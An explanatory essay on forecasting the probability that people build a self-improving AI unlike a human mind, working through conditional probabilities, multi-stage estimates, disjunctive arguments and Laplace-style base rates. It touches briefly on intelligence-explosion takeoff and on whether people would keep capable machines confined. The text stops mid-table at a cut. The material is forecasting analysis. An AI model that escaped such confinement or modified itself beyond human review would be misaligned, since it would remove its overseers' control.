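# How likely are humans to build a self-improving program that does not think like a human?

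## The question and its two parts

A self-improving program changes itself, or the programs that succeed it, in ways that improve performance. Modest ones have existed for decades. An ambitious one would design AI well enough that each version could build a better version. The mathematician I. J. Good, and later the writer Vernor Vinge, suggested that this process could end in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who write about that idea mostly ask when it might happen and how dangerous it would be. Two other questions are what sort of program would do it and how likely people are to build one.

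Somebody asked this question in 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in a thread titled *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* The thread began by asking when, if decades pass without an "AI takeoff" (the forum's term for runaway self-improvement by a machine), one should start to doubt that it will ever come. One commenter supposed that a program capable of takeoff would have to master human language and deal with people, but conceded that this was a weak intuition based on a very small sample of minds. Another thought that, with so many kinds of mind possible, the best design for self-optimization was unlikely to be roughly human. Someone then asked whether there is any way to think about the odds of humans inventing a program that can optimize itself and does not resemble a human mind. The commenter who replied said "I'm not sure" and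 explained that guessing about particular types of self-optimizing system would first require a better understanding of whether humans can build such systems at all, and why.

This sounds like a refusal to answer, but it contains the right first step. Write S for the event that people build a self-improving program, and D for the event that the program differs from the human mind. Then

P(S and D) = P(S) × P(D|S)

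where P(D|S) is a conditional probability: the probability of D given that S has happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people build a self-improving program in 60 of 100 equally likely futures, and that the program is unlike a human mind in 45 of those 60. Then P(S) is 0.60, P(D|S) is 45/60, or 0.75, and their product is 0.45. Of the other 55 futures, 15 have a self-improving program with a humanlike design and 40 have no self-improving program. If P(S) were only 0.20 and P(D|S) stayed the same, the product would drop to 0.15. So someone can be fairly sure that a self-improving program would be unlike a human mind and still doubt that anyone will ever build one.

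The probability of D has to be conditional on S because almost every existing program, such as a spreadsheet, is unlike a human mind, so the plain probability P(D) is a poor guide to the programs that could improve themselves. The "why" in the 2011 reply matters too, because a reason for believing in S often supports a view about D. Someone who believes in S because the brain is a working example that engineers could copy has grounds for a low P(D|S), while someone who believes in it because machine learning keeps advancing with little help from neuroscience has grounds for a high one.

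### Grades of self-improvement

P(S) depends heavily on what counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, excludes programs that change themselves without getting better, such as computer viruses that scramble their own code to escape detection. Ordinary learning is usually excluded too because, as Turchin (2018) explains in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, it adds knowledge without large changes to the program's structure. But he grants that learning in a neural network is much like changing the program, so the boundary is not sharp. Self-improvement beyond ordinary learning can be divided into four grades.

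**Tuning its own parameters.** The program keeps a fixed method and searches for settings that score better. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, score them for fitness and build new candidates from the best. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds automated tuning of hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains) and automated search for neural-network architectures, and counts both as weak improvement loops already in use. Gains tend to become rarer and smaller as the search continues, and it seldom produces a fundamentally better method.

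An AI agent can improve itself by rewriting its own code or tools. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², an AI research agent from Weco AI that edits its own code. It proposes changes, runs the modified versions on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps the changes that do best on hidden evaluations. Each accepted version becomes the agent that is edited in the next round. Agents that rewrite themselves mostly change their harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model) and leave the trained model unchanged.

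Access to its own code does not guarantee that a program can improve itself much. Yampolskiy imagines someone taking a compiler-like program that makes other programs run faster and applying it to its own source code. The first pass might bring a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, but after a few more the gain is zero. The first two passes together give about 24 per cent (1.20 × 1.03), and later passes add little.

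**The AI does much of the research on its successor.** It proposes experiments, runs them, and helps design and train the next system. The top of this grade is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that "we are not there yet."

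Writers disagree about what to call the work when humans and machines share it, short of full autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, and does not require a single AI that rewrites itself. It does require a statement of how much the humans do, and where. Yampolskiy used a stricter definition. He classed a joint team of humans and AI as "indirect" recursive improvement, and he was reluctant to call it self-improvement when human scientists use ever better software to write ever better AI, because the scientists themselves do not change. S may already be under way in some form on the broad reading, but has not begun on the strict one.

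**Self-sustaining improvement** means that each improvement speeds up the next by enough that progress accelerates without added human effort. Whether this happens depends on how much faster each improvement makes the system at research and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first improvement takes 12 months and each one makes the system 10 per cent faster at research. If each improvement is 20 per cent harder to find than the last, the second takes 12 × 1.20 / 1.10, or about 13.1 months, and the third takes 14.3. Progress slows down even though the system is improving its own ability to improve. If each improvement is only 5 per cent harder to find, the second takes about 11.5 months and the third 10.9, so progress accelerates. A difference of a few percentage points in how much harder improvements become can therefore decide whether progress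 speeds up or slows down, and nobody knows how to measure that well in advance.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for strong self-improvement more loosely, by asking whether the improvement mechanism has improved, and holds that no deployed system has convincingly passed. This test can be hard to apply because a change to the mechanism may not make it better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction between structural recursion, in which later versions inherit a change to the mechanism, and effective recursion, in which the change also makes the mechanism produce better successors than it did before. The slowing example above would pass even the test of effective recursion, at least for a while, without ever taking off.

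The commenters of 2011 were talking about takeoff, so they must have meant something close to self-sustaining improvement. If S means "at least this grade", a higher grade can't have a higher P(S). Two people who give very different estimates of P(S) may have different grades in mind.

Programs within each grade can also differ in who checks that a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by whether a person reviews each change, a person audits an automatic signal, or no person is involved. It calls improvement "bounded" if it is measured against a fixed, external standard, and "open-ended" if the system also alters the standard or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the work it covers is bounded. A program that rewrites much of its own code can still be tightly constrained if people control the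 test it has to pass.

### Senses of difference

"Does not resemble a human mind" is vaguer still. It could refer to any of these:

- *Origin.* Did the builders copy the system from a brain?
- *Architecture and algorithms.* What parts does it have, and what procedures do they carry out? A chess engine that examines millions of positions a second plays the same game as a grandmaster who considers a handful, and gets to its move by a very different procedure.
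- *Internal representations.* How does it encode what it knows? Two systems with unlike architectures might end up sorting animals or words by the same features, and two with the same architecture might not.
- *Behaviour and motives.* What does it do, and toward what goals?

A machine could be like a human in one of these senses but not the other. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) discusses a machine whose builders study the human brain and copy some key features of its architecture. Copying those features would not in itself give the machine compassion. The machine would be like a human in parts of its architecture but quite possibly not in its motives, so whether D holds depends on which sense the speaker meant.

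Read plainly, the 2011 question is about design, so origin and architecture are the natural senses to start from. They also matter most to someone who wonders whether AI has to wait for neuroscience. Someone who worries about what the machine would do cares about its motives, and might not mind how it works inside. In every sense except perhaps origin, difference is a matter of degree, and people haven't agreed on how much is enough.

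S can also affect D. Yampolskiy thinks a strongly self-improving system might replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, so a program that began as humanlike might not remain so for long. It seems cleanest to judge D on the program as people build it, before it has rewritten itself, though this choice makes D somewhat less probable than judging it later would.

### Three routes to a machine as capable as a human

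A program might need near-human-level machine intelligence to do serious research on its successor. Human-level here means able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. But Turchin points out that self-improvement could start in a system that is strong at writing code and weak at much else. Eth describes three main routes to human-level intelligence.

Programmers build *de novo AI* by devising algorithms that produce intelligence, without copying the brain's design. *Brain-inspired AI*, which Eth calls neuromorphic, borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In *whole brain emulation*, technicians scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer in enough detail that it behaves as that brain would. Eth puts the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

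De novo AI satisfies D in origin by definition, and a faithful emulation fails D in all four senses. Designs between these two are harder to classify. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that an AI that copies only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike humans, and that a crude emulation might manage some human tasks but be alien in other ways. Surveys have asked researchers how brain-like the first human-level machine will be, but the answers don't settle D unless we also know what counts as "brain-like".

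The order in which the routes succeed also matters. Eth expects that if emulation came first, a shift to de novo AI would probably follow, because the brain's architecture limits how far an emulation can go. The first self-improving program might then be humanlike even if a later one is not. The probability that people ever build a self-improving program unlike a human mind is therefore at least as high as the probability that their first one is, and possibly much higher. Emulated people might do the building, and the person asking can decide whether they count as "humans." That person can also choose the deadline, which matters because the probability by 2050 may be lower than the probability of it ever happening.

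### Base rates, and two ways to forecast

Some estimates of P(S) and P(D|S) rely on past cases. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. If 3 of 20 comparable research programmes reached their goal within fifty years, the base rate is 15 per cent, though most of the argument will be about which programmes count as comparable. Forecasting from similar past cases is called taking the *outside view*, while taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as what AIDE² can do to its own code and what it still lacks.

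The discussion under the reading-group summary has a good example of the outside view. One commenter observed that technological progress almost always goes fairly smoothly, and found it strange that people expect AI to arrive in a jump. Others offered exceptions. Nuclear bombs were far more powerful than any earlier bomb. The designer of a cipher named Nimbus believed that breaking it would take at least as much work as trying all 2^128 keys, but an analyst broke it in about 2^10 steps. The Nimbus case is weaker than it first appears, because the break came within a year of publication and, as the person who raised it acknowledged, old ciphers rarely fall like this. Whether it belongs in the reference class depends on whether AI, after decades of effort, is more like a new cipher or an old one.

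## Multiplying the steps of an argument

A forecaster who takes the inside view still has to turn the details into a probability. One common method is to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The formula for P(S and D) has two steps, and a forecaster can break P(S) down further in the same way.

The steps usually come from Good and Vinge's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all such work could design still better machines. Vinge described a similar sequence in 1993 and called its end point the Singularity, a change so great that a "post-human era" would follow.

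### Nielsen's calculation

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's sequence into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed humans.
- C: the world changes enormously as a result.

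C can only happen if B does, and B can only happen if A does, so

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend for each factor, given how little even experts understood about brains and intelligence. He thought that justifying a p(A) of 0.01 would take a deep insight that nobody had into how human thought differs from computation. Justifying 0.99 would mean ruling out both unknown obstacles and a major collapse of civilisation, to which he gave a probability of at least a few per cent over a century. He also cited research on overconfidence, including a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

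Nielsen settled on 0.1 to 0.9 for both p(A) and p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B). Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives 72.9 per cent. He regarded both ends as extreme. For a more moderate person, he used 0.2 to 0.8 for both p(A) and p(B|A), and 0.3 to 0.8 for p(C|B), which give roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

B is close to S in its strongest sense, self-sustaining improvement, while C concerns what happens to the world afterwards. Without the last factor, Nielsen's wide ranges put B between 1 and 81 per cent, and his moderate ones between 4 and 64 per cent. We can't learn much about how likely B is from ranges this wide. Nielsen only wanted to know whether people who call the Singularity nonsense could justify the tiny probability they implicitly give it. He concluded that they couldn't, though some of his readers thought it premature to put any number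 on such an event.

The formula depends on how Nielsen defined the events. B is about "those computers", so it requires A by definition. But if Turchin is right that self-improvement could start in a system that writes code well and does little else, S could happen without A, and p(B|A) × p(A) leaves out that possibility. A reader made a similar point about C, arguing that software of merely human intelligence could transform the economy because people could copy it at will and run it fast.

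### Splitting a step

More seriously, the answer depends on how many steps the forecaster writes down. One commenter inserted an extra step between B and C, that the new intelligences take any interest in humanity and the physical world rather than withdraw into virtual worlds of their own. If each of the two resulting steps gets the range that Nielsen gave the original one, 0.2 to 0.9, then p(C|B) runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The low end of p(C) falls from 0.2 per cent to 0.04 per cent and the high end from 73 to 66 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. For the answer to stay the same, each of the two steps would need a range of about 0.45 to 0.95.

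The commenter then wrote a longer chain with eight main steps, including that someone invents suitable software, that hardware becomes fast enough, and that someone is willing to let the program run long enough to develop. If each step is given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the product ranges from one in 100 million to 43 per cent.

Nielsen replied that his formula is an identity, and that splitting a step correctly cannot change the final probability. He also suggested checking the estimates by multiplying a stretch of the chain and reading the product as a claim about the world. Suppose a sceptic puts four steps between building an intelligent machine and letting it operate freely, and gives each an even chance. The product is 1/16, so the sceptic is claiming a probability of about 94 per cent that people would keep such machines confined. Nielsen thought this absurd, since very few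 important technologies have stayed confined for long, and concluded that the sceptic's four numbers must be too low.

Nielsen was right about the identity, and his check is a good one. But the commenter found a weakness in it, because there is no reason to treat three as the correct number of steps. A range like 0.1 to 0.9 expresses ignorance about one step of a certain size. Someone who divides that step has to give the parts higher probabilities, and can't work out how much higher just from knowing little about the subject.

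### One path or many

Alexander Kruel, who wrote sceptically about AI risk on LessWrong, argued that an intelligence explosion depends on five premises all being true. Fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human ability). People must also develop AGI quickly. Kruel used antimatter to show that something can be physically possible but not economically feasible. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but he cited an estimate that producing it would take 2 billion years.

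He gave no numbers, but a conclusion that depends on five uncertain premises looks improbable. If each premise had a probability of 0.5 and they were independent, the probability that all five were true would be about 3 per cent. One reader objected that economic feasibility already implies physical possibility, and that not all the premises are necessary, so the product is at best a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

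The objection changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose economic feasibility has an unconditional probability of 0.5. It already implies physical and logical possibility, so only the other two premises, at 0.5 each, reduce the probability further. All five then hold with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If the five together are enough to produce an explosion, its probability is at least 12.5 per cent. It could be higher, because an explosion might follow a slow development of AGI, or a laboratory might deliberately build a kind of self-improvement that would not have arisen by default. But economic feasibility does seem necessary for an explosion, so on these numbers Kruel's list implies a probability between 12.5 and 50 per cent.

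Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon instead treated an intelligence explosion as a *disjunctive* event, which happens if any one of several paths succeeds, rather than a *conjunctive* event, which happens only if every requirement is met. They compared it to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about through many different paths, and cited research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people underestimate the likelihood of disjunctive events.

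An outcome can be much more likely when there are several ways to reach it. If three independent routes to a self-improving program each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 66 per cent. With ten such routes, it rises to about 97 per cent.

Kruel's *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* answers the many-paths argument with the example of a shopper named Mary. She will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, so a purchase seems likely. But whatever her reason, she can buy something only if she has money and the shop is open. She can't be more likely to buy something than the shop is to be open, however many reasons she has.

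For self-improvement, the shared requirement might be that improvements do not become too hard to find too quickly. If this has a probability of 0.4, and each route has a 30 per cent chance when it holds and none when it fails, three routes now give 0.4 × 0.66, or about 26 per cent. Ten routes give 39 per cent, and adding more can never raise the total above 40 per cent. Someone who overlooked the shared requirement would treat the ten routes as independent, each with a 12 per cent chance, and get 72 per cent.

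Only some of these routes lead to a program unlike a human mind. Whole brain emulation, if it is one of the three, adds to P(S) but not to the probability of S and D together. The other two routes give a joint probability of at most 0.4 × 0.51, or about 20 per cent, even if every program they produce counts as unlike a human mind.

One commenter told Kruel that the dichotomy is false, since the same event can logically be written either as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had remarked in 2011 that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like the product of indefinitely many conditions. So labeling an event "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" does very little to show how likely it is. It is more useful to know which requirements the routes to the event share, and how probable those requirements are.

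Listing alternatives can also exaggerate a probability. TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* that someone who slightly overestimates each of many paths and adds them up will badly overestimate the total. If ten mutually exclusive paths each have a true probability of 3 per cent and a forecaster gives each 6, the forecaster's total will be 60 per cent instead of 30. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum openly; more often, people just call the case disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit.

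### The multiple stage fallacy

The best-known criticism of multiplying many steps is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Its main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent.

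Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to condition each stage's probability on the candidate having passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so a forecaster should raise his estimated chance of passing the fifth. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Let there be a 10 per cent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 0.45. His chance at the opening stage is about 50 per cent. A forecaster who uses that figure six times gets about 1.5 per cent, but the correct answer is

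0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.06

or four times as much. After four successes, the probability that the candidate is strong has risen from 10 to 64 per cent, and he has a 59 per cent chance of passing the remaining two.

People can make the same mistake when they estimate p(B|A). If engineers build a machine as intelligent as a human, that is some evidence that intelligence is easier to engineer than people had feared. Someone who estimates p(B|A) while picturing the problem as still very hard will probably give too low a number.

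Yudkowsky had two other complaints. People often treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, as with some of Kruel's premises. They also avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a proposition whose correct probability is 0.9, divided into 24 parts. Giving each part 0.95 seems generous, but the product is only 0.29. Reaching 0.9 takes about 0.996 for each part, which seems overconfident. Nielsen's refusal to go much above 0.9 for any step lowers the product mildly in a chain of three, but would lower it severely in a chain of 24.

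Yudkowsky also criticized a chain of probabilities by Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He said he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter, and that he had no motive to list too many obstacles because he had wanted cryonics to succeed. He conceded that it is hard to take in several surprising successes when they are only imagined, and that his original estimate had given too much probability to failure for "other" reasons.

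Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step of a sales process, and he thought it did much better there than guessing the final rate directly. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled its top forecasters using the method all the time. This is encouraging, but businesses can correct their estimates by watching thousands of customers at each step, and nobody has watched a machine go from human-level intelligence to self-sustaining improvement.

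Silver's forecast is weak evidence on the other side, since it is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong. Arbital's wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* says that a low estimate in advance might have been reasonable. Silver's clearer mistake was to give Trump a 50 per cent chance at each late stage even on the assumption that he had passed the early ones. A reply to the dialogue points out that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is true, and that the errors come from treating optional stages as required and from conditioning badly. "Fallacy" is therefore a misleading name for the method, but the warning is sound, and the danger grows with the number of stages.

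### When each step is a spread of estimates

Nielsen's extremes come from being as doubtful as possible, or as confident as possible, about every step. Many people would be doubtful about some steps and confident about others. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates covered these mixtures with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study whether other civilisations exist in the universe.

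Bates asked 42 people for the probabilities of six successive steps towards an AI catastrophe. That event is different from S, but the method would work for any chain of steps. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7 per cent. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the 5,000 products, which gives very small values much more weight than an ordinary average does, was 1.6 per cent. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or more.

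The results cluster at the low end because a high draw can't make up for a low one. Four draws of 0.6 and one of 0.1 multiply to about 1.3 per cent, and even a sixth draw of 1.0 doesn't raise the product.

A chain of three steps is small enough to work out in full. Let each step have an even chance of being 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 0.9 | Combinations | Product |
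|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Half the combinations give less than 1 per cent, and the geometric mean is 2.7 per cent. But the ordinary average of the eight products is 12.5 per cent, the same as multiplying three averages of 0.5. Someone who has to bet on the event and can't tell which combination is true should use 12.5 per cent, so the event is as likely as the simple product suggested. The spread means that a forecaster who learned more would probably lower the estimate, but would occasionally have to raise it a lot. For the same reason, Bates's 1.6 per cent is a poor replacement for 18.7 per cent as a single probability, though it is the essay's headline figure.

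Bates considered the objection that adding uncertain steps could make the result arbitrarily low, and tested it by merging the six steps into four. Very low products became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

Correlation is a bigger problem, and Bates acknowledged that the method handles it badly. Picking each step's answer from a different person removes any correlation between the answers. In the chain of three, suppose a single unknown fact, such as how hard intelligence is to engineer, makes the probability of every step either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two cases are equally likely. The product is then either 0.729 or 0.001, which averages 36.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if the steps were independent. This is the conditioning error again, since success at the early steps is evidence that the later ones are easier too.

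With S and D, though, a view that raises P(S) can lower P(D|S). Someone might be evenly divided between two views. On the first, whole brain emulation will work and will come first, so P(S) is 0.9 but P(D|S) is only 0.1. On the second, emulation will fail and other methods will struggle, so P(S) is 0.1 and P(D|S) is 0.9. The probability of both S and D is 9 per cent on either view, but averaging each factor across the two views before multiplying would give 25 per cent.

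Nielsen's ranges and Bates's survey answers are judgements. A forecaster who wants to rely less on judgement can start from the record of attempts so far, even if all have failed, using a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace.

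## Base rates for something that has never happened

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100 per cent, even after only three days. Laplace wanted a more cautious answer. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise after n in a row then works out at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For something that has failed n times in a row, the chance of success at the next trial is

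1/(n + 2)

The estimate is the share of successes among the real trials plus two imaginary earlier ones, one a success and one a failure, so it shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero.

### Seventy years without success

Nobody has counted attempts at self-sustaining improvement, but a forecaster can count the years people have spent trying to build AGI. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

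Davidson dated AI research from 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year. The chance of failure in all 16 years up to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81

Almost everything cancels, which leaves 65/81, or 80 per cent. AGI by 2036 therefore has a probability of about 20 per cent.

Other starting dates give very different answers. Starting the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 43 per cent. Starting in 1800, with the industrial revolution, gives 7 per cent. Someone could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and start in 5000 BC, which gives about 0.2 per cent.

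The length of a trial matters too, though mostly in the early years of research. With one-year trials, Laplace's rule gives a 91 per cent chance of AGI within the first ten years. Two-year trials give 83 per cent and one-month trials 99 per cent. Estimated from 2020, all three give a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2036. But if a trial is a year of work by one researcher, the chance by 2036 rises to 71 per cent, because many more people now work on AI.

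Davidson attributed the problem to the first trial, which Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate but still leave it too high, because the rule takes no other reason for doubt into account. He gave the example of someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month, ignoring the fact that most buildings last far longer.

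### Choosing the first-trial probability

His remedy was to estimate the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year before any failures, from other cases. He called the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a starting estimate that draws on how research projects usually go but not on how AI works. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success at the next trial after n failures is

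1/(N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Setting N to 300 is equivalent to having seen one success and 299 failures before 1956. The median waiting time is N − 1 trials, because the chance of success within that many trials is exactly half.

Davidson looked for a suitable N in four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
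|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

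For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that failed, so his conservative reading allows only a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, equivalent to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The technologies under development in 2020 are a check on the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive within a decade, the first-trial probability must be too high.

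The limit of 1/130 comes from assuming that two technological developments in history have transformed society as much as AGI would. AGI is only one possible cause of such a transformation, so it should have a lower yearly chance than transformations in general. The figure for conjectures has the best data behind it, because the research group AI Impacts measured how long mathematicians took to settle them. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

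Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

The central case takes only a few steps. In 1956, the chance of success in the first year is 1/300. After 64 failures it is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. For the 16 years to 2036, the formula gives

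16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379

or 4.2 per cent. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 8.9 per cent instead, and 1/1000 gives 1.5 per cent.

Past failure lowers this estimate only slightly. If nobody had tried before 2020, the central case would give 16/315, or 5.1 per cent, so 64 years of failure lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, they lower it by only a tenth of a point. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised that it did not arrive in a few decades. The long record of failure is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability, and a forecaster who arrives at 1 per cent must have thought from the start that AGI was very hard.

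For the same reason, the starting date matters much less. In the central case, starting in 2000 rather than 1956 raises the estimate from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC still lowers it to 0.2 per cent, but only if a year of the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate was about 3 per cent.

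He also varied the weight of the single imaginary success. Replacing it with half a success makes each failure count double, which lowers the yearly chance in 2020 to 1/(300 + 128) and the figure for 2036 to 3.6 per cent. He preferred values between a half and one because more extreme values produce strange updates. With a tenth of a success, for example, someone who initially gave AGI a yearly chance of 1/100 would cut it to 1/600 after 50 failures, even though 50 failures at those odds are not very surprising.

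### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, since a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Each doubling of total effort then has the same chance of success, which fits the common finding that ideas get harder to find as a field grows.

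He calibrated this against research in general. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, and he assumed that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. AI grew faster, at about 11 per cent a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate each calendar year contains about 2.5 ordinary years of progress. The 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years ahead become about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

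40/(299 + 159 + 40)

or 8 per cent. Faster growth adds failures as well as chances, but it still doubles the estimate.

His third kind of trial was a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to train an AI system. To compare computation with research, he used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. The total number of researcher-years had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

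The forecast then depends on how much computation people will buy. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. If the largest training run by then cost $100 million, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 per cent; if it cost $100 billion, the chance was 13 per cent. He combined these estimates with models based on biology, such as one that gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. The combined central estimate was 15 per cent.

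For his overall estimate, he first gave 30 per cent of the weight to each kind of trial and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. The result was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. A pessimistic set of choices, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and no weight on computation, gave about 1 per cent by 2036. An optimistic set, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, most of the weight on research and computation, and a start in 2000, gave 18 per cent by 2036. He said that he chose the weights by intuition.

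Some of Davidson's assumptions soon went out of date. In 2020 the largest training run he knew of was for the language model GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed Davidson's lower figure for 2036 thirteen years early. Outside analysts also estimate that GPT-4's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while Davidson took 10²⁴ as the amount a human brain performs in thirty years. Faster spending raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 because it fits more trials into the years before then, but the trials that have already taken place without producing AGI count as failures and lower it.

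On the calendar count, a forecaster in 2026 who thinks that nobody has built AGI yet counts 70 years of failure and has ten years left until the deadline, so the central case gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. The yearly chance has hardly changed since 2020, from 1/364 to 1/370, and the estimate has fallen mostly because the deadline is closer. AI systems improved enormously over those six years, but the calculation leaves that out. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust using what they knew about AI itself. By 2026 there is a lot of this evidence, so 2.6 per cent is a poor final estimate.

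### Ten drawers

The person who started the 2011 thread expected the chance of a takeoff within the next ten years to rise at first, and asked whether it should ever start to fall if nothing happened. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from the first year without a takeoff, because the rule treats each year as another attempt at the same task. One commenter compared the problem to a search for something that may not be there, where the chance need not fall from the first failure.

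Suppose that a letter is in one of ten drawers, all equally likely. Eight of the drawers are in a desk and the other two are somewhere out of reach. Someone opens the desk drawers one at a time and finds them empty:

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the next drawer holds the letter | Chance that the letter is in the desk |
|---|---|---|
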